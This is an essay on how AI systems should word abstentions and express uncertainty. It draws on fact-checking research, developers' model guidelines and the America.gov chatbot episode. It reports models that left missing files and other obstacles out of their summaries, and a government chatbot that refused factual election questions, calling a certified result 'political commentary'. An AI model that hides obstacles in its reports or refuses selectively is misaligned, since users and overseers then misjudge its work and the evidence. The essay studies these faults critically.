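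Most confident guesses fall between lies and honest mistakes. Probes of models' activations show internal signs that a question lacks an answer, but the model may not be able to use those signs. Similarly, a thermometer may reveal a fever in someone who feels well, and that person isn't lying when they say they are fine. There is better evidence that a model can use a sign if the sign affects what the model does. Changing the internal confidence of Google's Gemma model changed how often it declined to answer, so at least some models have the information in a form that can influence their answers.

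A guess isn't a lie in the usual sense, because a liar believes that the statement is false. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit* (2005), describes a speaker who doesn't care whether a statement is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply this description to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, arguing that such systems aim at plausible text and have no concern for truth. They think "mistake" is as unsuitable a word as "lie", because a model produces true and false statements in the same way. Their account fits a model that guesses regardless of its confidence, but it fits less well if the model declines more often on questions it would have got wrong, because its replies then depend, if imperfectly, on whether they are likely to be true.

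Sometimes the missing grounds for a claim are easy to identify. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests OpenAI's newest models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. If a model summarises a set of files without saying that one was missing, the user will assume it read them all and will be misled even if every sentence in the summary is true.

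Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models could often have reported the obstacles using information they already had. The omissions weren't necessarily meant to deceive, since a model may have learned that users prefer a tidy report. The new models scored about the same as the old one on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so the finding is about a particular habit, not a general decline in honesty.

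Companies that deploy a model are also responsible for being honest about its reliability. Suppose a company tests its fact-checker and finds that its unqualified verdicts on local government are right 70% of the time. If the company releases these verdicts without telling users that figure, it knowingly gives them a false impression of the tool's reliability. This would be misleading even if the model had no internal sign of its errors.

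### When declining misleads

"I can't tell" is also an assertion, because it suggests that the system has considered the available evidence and found that it doesn't settle the claim. If the system has Ashcombe's complete bank statements and they show a single transfer, "I can't tell" gives the resident a false impression of the evidence, just as an unfounded "true" would.

An unwarranted neutral verdict is not always a deliberate evasion. DebateCV is a fact-checking system in which two models argue opposite sides of a claim and a third, the moderator, gives a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues report that a moderator without special training tended to choose a neutral verdict even when the evidence was decisive. Training it on artificial debates corrected this tendency. The debate format may be one cause, since opposing arguments of equal length and fluency can make a one-sided question look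 open.

A chatbot can create the same effect in a single reply. Suppose the bank, the auditor and the contractor all confirm that the council paid once, and an anonymous post says it paid twice. "Some sources report one payment, while others report two" is accurate, but a reader would probably think the evidence was about even. Giving each side a sentence is fair when the evidence is balanced, but here it leaves out the most useful fact, that everyone with access to the accounts agrees.

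Silence chosen to avoid controversy can also mislead. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec said that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. This is too strong as a general rule, since a tax office's chatbot that won't recommend films has no agenda about films. The objection has more force when a system chooses which questions on a subject to answer according to whom the answers would embarrass.

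Accuracy figures don't reveal that kind of selection. Suppose public records support 50 of a politician's claims and contradict another 50. A chatbot that confirms the first 50 and refuses to discuss the rest makes no errors, so its selective risk is 0. A reader who relies on its verdicts will see only claims that were confirmed. To detect this, a tester would have to compare how often the chatbot stays silent when the records support a claim and when they contradict it.

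### The America.gov chatbot

This problem arose in September 2026 with the chatbot on America.gov, which President Donald Trump launched on the 29th as a single place to find federal information and services. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and based its answers on official sources, which contradicted a number of the president's claims. The CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale listed several examples, summarised in Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). The chatbot gave the certified result of the 2020 election, 306 electoral votes for Joe Biden and 232 for Trump, and said that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025.

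The chatbot then began refusing some of these questions. Weissert et al. (2026) report in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the Associated Press noticed the change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the election, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the chatbot gave a definite answer about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, refused to answer that afternoon, and was answering similar questions again by the evening.

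On Wednesday the chatbot's answers varied between users. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, got a refusal at about 9:15 a.m., while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. Rewording a question sometimes changed the answer. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers like those from shortly after the launch. Dale wrote on Wednesday that the chatbot would no longer answer a question about inflation. But The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the chatbot rejected the claim of the "worst inflation ever" on the same day. Both accounts can be right if the answers varied from hour to hour or from user to user.

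The cause is unknown. The Associated Press blamed the White House in its headline, and Dale thought the administration appeared to have changed the chatbot. AFP said it was unclear whether anyone had altered the settings. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz some harmless explanations. An election question may be so near the threshold for what the models class as "too political" that chance determines the response. Gemini and Grok may have different thresholds, and the site may repeat stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, also thought chance could be the cause, but said the restrictions could be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

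The official response doesn't settle the matter. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reports that the White House replied to Dale's questions about the contradictions on the day of the launch, saying in an unsigned email that America.gov would "continue to be updated" with new features and the most accurate federal information. A similar statement to Lotz didn't explain the refusals, and the General Services Administration, a federal agency, didn't immediately answer questions about the chatbot's restrictions.

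The refusals can be assessed without knowing who or what caused them. Lotz's read, in part, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." This is a refusal rather than an abstention, because the chatbot didn't claim that the evidence was inadequate and had given the result from official records a day earlier. An operator can reasonably keep elections off a website about passports and benefits, but calling a certified result commentary suggests that the winner is a matter of opinion. The reply also came directly after a sentence offering "official information", which includes the electoral count.

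A more honest refusal would have been "This service doesn't answer questions about elections. The National Archives publishes the official electoral college results." It would withhold the same fact without misdescribing it, and the user would know where to look.

Whether the refusals were one-sided is harder to judge. The journalists mostly asked about claims that federal records contradict, because those answers were newsworthy. If the chatbot had also refused questions whose answers would have pleased the president, the pattern would look like a clumsy ban on political questions. A fair test would be to ask the chatbot matched questions of both kinds many times, from different places, and count the refusals.

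### What developers ask of their models

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's rules for its own models apply to America.gov, which uses other companies' models. Both documents do address the faults in question. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranks no answer between a correct answer and a wrong one, is simpler than the first version, published in May 2024. That version ranked five outcomes from best to worst:

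1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking penalises both unfounded confidence and needless hedging. The RLCR reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score, produces the same order if declining to answer scores 0.

The 2024 document also advised models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. By that test, a model unsure of a museum's opening days should tell the teacher booking a coach about its doubt, but needn't tell the passer-by.

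OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the five values in the new version is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that doesn't mention a missing file violates the requirement to be truthful about what it does, even if it makes no false statement about the world. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully follow the revised document, according to a Reuters story relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

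The revision may not help much with difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples teach little about what to do when principles conflict. Abstention often involves such a conflict, as when a worried parent wants reassurance about a berry and the system has no grounds for giving it.

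*Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to follow the evidence even where that puts it at odds with an official scientific or government body. The second requirement would rule out treating "official sources" as the limit of what is true, though a service can still report only what those sources say if it tells users so. Several of America.gov's answers on its first day did this well. For example, the chatbot said that "official federal sources do not show" that widespread fraud changed the result, which is a claim about records it had.

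The constitution also asks Claude to be even-handed on political subjects without offering false balance. Where the evidence on a factual question is clear, Claude should normally say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Claude may decline to give an opinion on a contested moral question, but it shouldn't be vague to avoid an argument. When a business restricts the subjects Claude discusses, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere.

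OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives developers similar freedom by separating fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI relies on rules of action and Anthropic on character, and that the gap between them has widened. When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the two companies' documents give much the same guidance. The model should say that it is uncertain, and it shouldn't claim to be uncertain when it isn't. Both documents state aims, though, and only tests can establish whether a model meets them.

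### How readers respond to uncertainty

An honest abstention can still leave people with a wrong belief if they misread it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact checks written by a 2023 version of ChatGPT. These are its judgements:

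| ChatGPT's judgement | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact checks didn't significantly improve participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact checks written by people did improve it. Participants became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines it was unsure about.

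Participants may have understood "unsure" and sensibly taken it as a good sign. The table shows that 13 of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were true, and participants could have noticed how readily it called headlines false. The effect on false headlines also rests on only two of them, so their subjects may have contributed. Either way, "unsure" is evidence that a claim is true when a system declines to rule on 65% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Developers can check for this by measuring what share of the claims their system declines to rule on is true.

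Expressing uncertainty can also help people. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 participants answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because it suggests that medical knowledge is unsettled rather than that the particular answer may be wrong.

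The two experiments measured different things. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants still received an answer and learned how far to trust it. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, "unsure" replaced the verdict, so participants had to work out what it implied.

Without such signals, people tend to trust models too much. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to its real accuracy. How well this remedy works depends on how closely the model's internal confidence matches its accuracy.

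Many people worry that readers will trust a source less if it admits uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues studied news-style reports of figures such as unemployment. Giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. The study used official statistics, not chatbot answers, but the result suggests that a specific admission may reduce trust less than a general one.

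### Four ways to word an abstention

Suppose a resident asks whether Ashcombe's council paid its contractor twice in March. The council hasn't published its statements for the month, and the system knows only that about one such claim in 20 turns out to be true. It could decline in any of these ways:

| Wording | What the resident gains | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | A warning not to rely on the system | The resident can't tell whether records are missing, the search failed or the subject is off limits |
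| "There is about a 5% chance that it did." | A figure to act on | It may sound like evidence about this payment |
| "I can't tell, because the council hasn't published its March statements." | The reason, and a place to look | It gives no idea of the odds, and may sound like an accusation of secrecy |
| "If the complete statements show two transfers for that invoice, it did. If they show one, it didn't." | A way to settle the claim | It is little use to someone who can't get the statements |

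A bare "I don't know" is true and quick, and it is enough when there is nothing more to tell, as with a stranger's birthday. But when the system gives no reason, readers supply their own. If they have seen it reject many rumours, they may take an "I don't know" about another as a hint that the rumour is true, as DeVerna and colleagues' participants perhaps did.

A probability is useful to someone who has to act before the evidence arrives. It also satisfies the rules of assertion, provided that the system has grounds for the figure. The 5% comes from other councils and other invoices, so the system should say so: "About one claim like this in 20 turns out to be true, but I have nothing on this payment." Readers are less likely to misread numbers than words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por,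 2009), many readers took the panel's phrase "very likely", which officially meant a probability above 90%, to mean something considerably lower. Printing the numbers beside the words brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

Naming the missing evidence is usually the most useful part of an abstention. Pavlíček and colleagues report that professional fact-checkers want automated explanations to identify the evidence behind a verdict and state what is uncertain or missing. The reason also lets the resident judge whether the system looked in the right place. A resident who knows that the statements went online this morning can supply the link, which they wouldn't think to do after a bare "I don't know". But the reason given has to be the real one. If the statements are public and the search timed out, the system should report the failed search and not blame the council.

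The conditional verdict is best for someone who can inspect the records, such as the finance officer or an auditor. The system can give it honestly without having seen the statements, because it covers only what would follow from them. The same form works when a claim is vague: "If you mean two instalments of one bill, that's normal. If you mean the same bill paid in full twice, I can't tell without the statements." This saves the resident a round of clarification. The conditional form becomes unwieldy when the verdict depends on many things, and a careless reader may remember only the half that confirms their suspicion.

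The experiments described here didn't compare these four wordings, so the choice depends on what each one tells the user. For most residents, a short combination would work best: "I can't tell whether the council paid twice, because it hasn't published its March statements. Duplicate payments are uncommon. The finance office could settle it by checking whether two transfers carry the same invoice number." The abstention comes first, so someone who reads only the first sentence won't come away with a verdict. Adding background would be risky, because Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone increased people's confidence.

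When the evidence conflicts, the system should describe the conflict. For example, if it tells a resident, "The bank statement shows one payment, but the contractor's books show two receipts," the resident can ask the contractor about the second receipt. If it said only "There isn't enough evidence," the resident would look for documents that the system already has.
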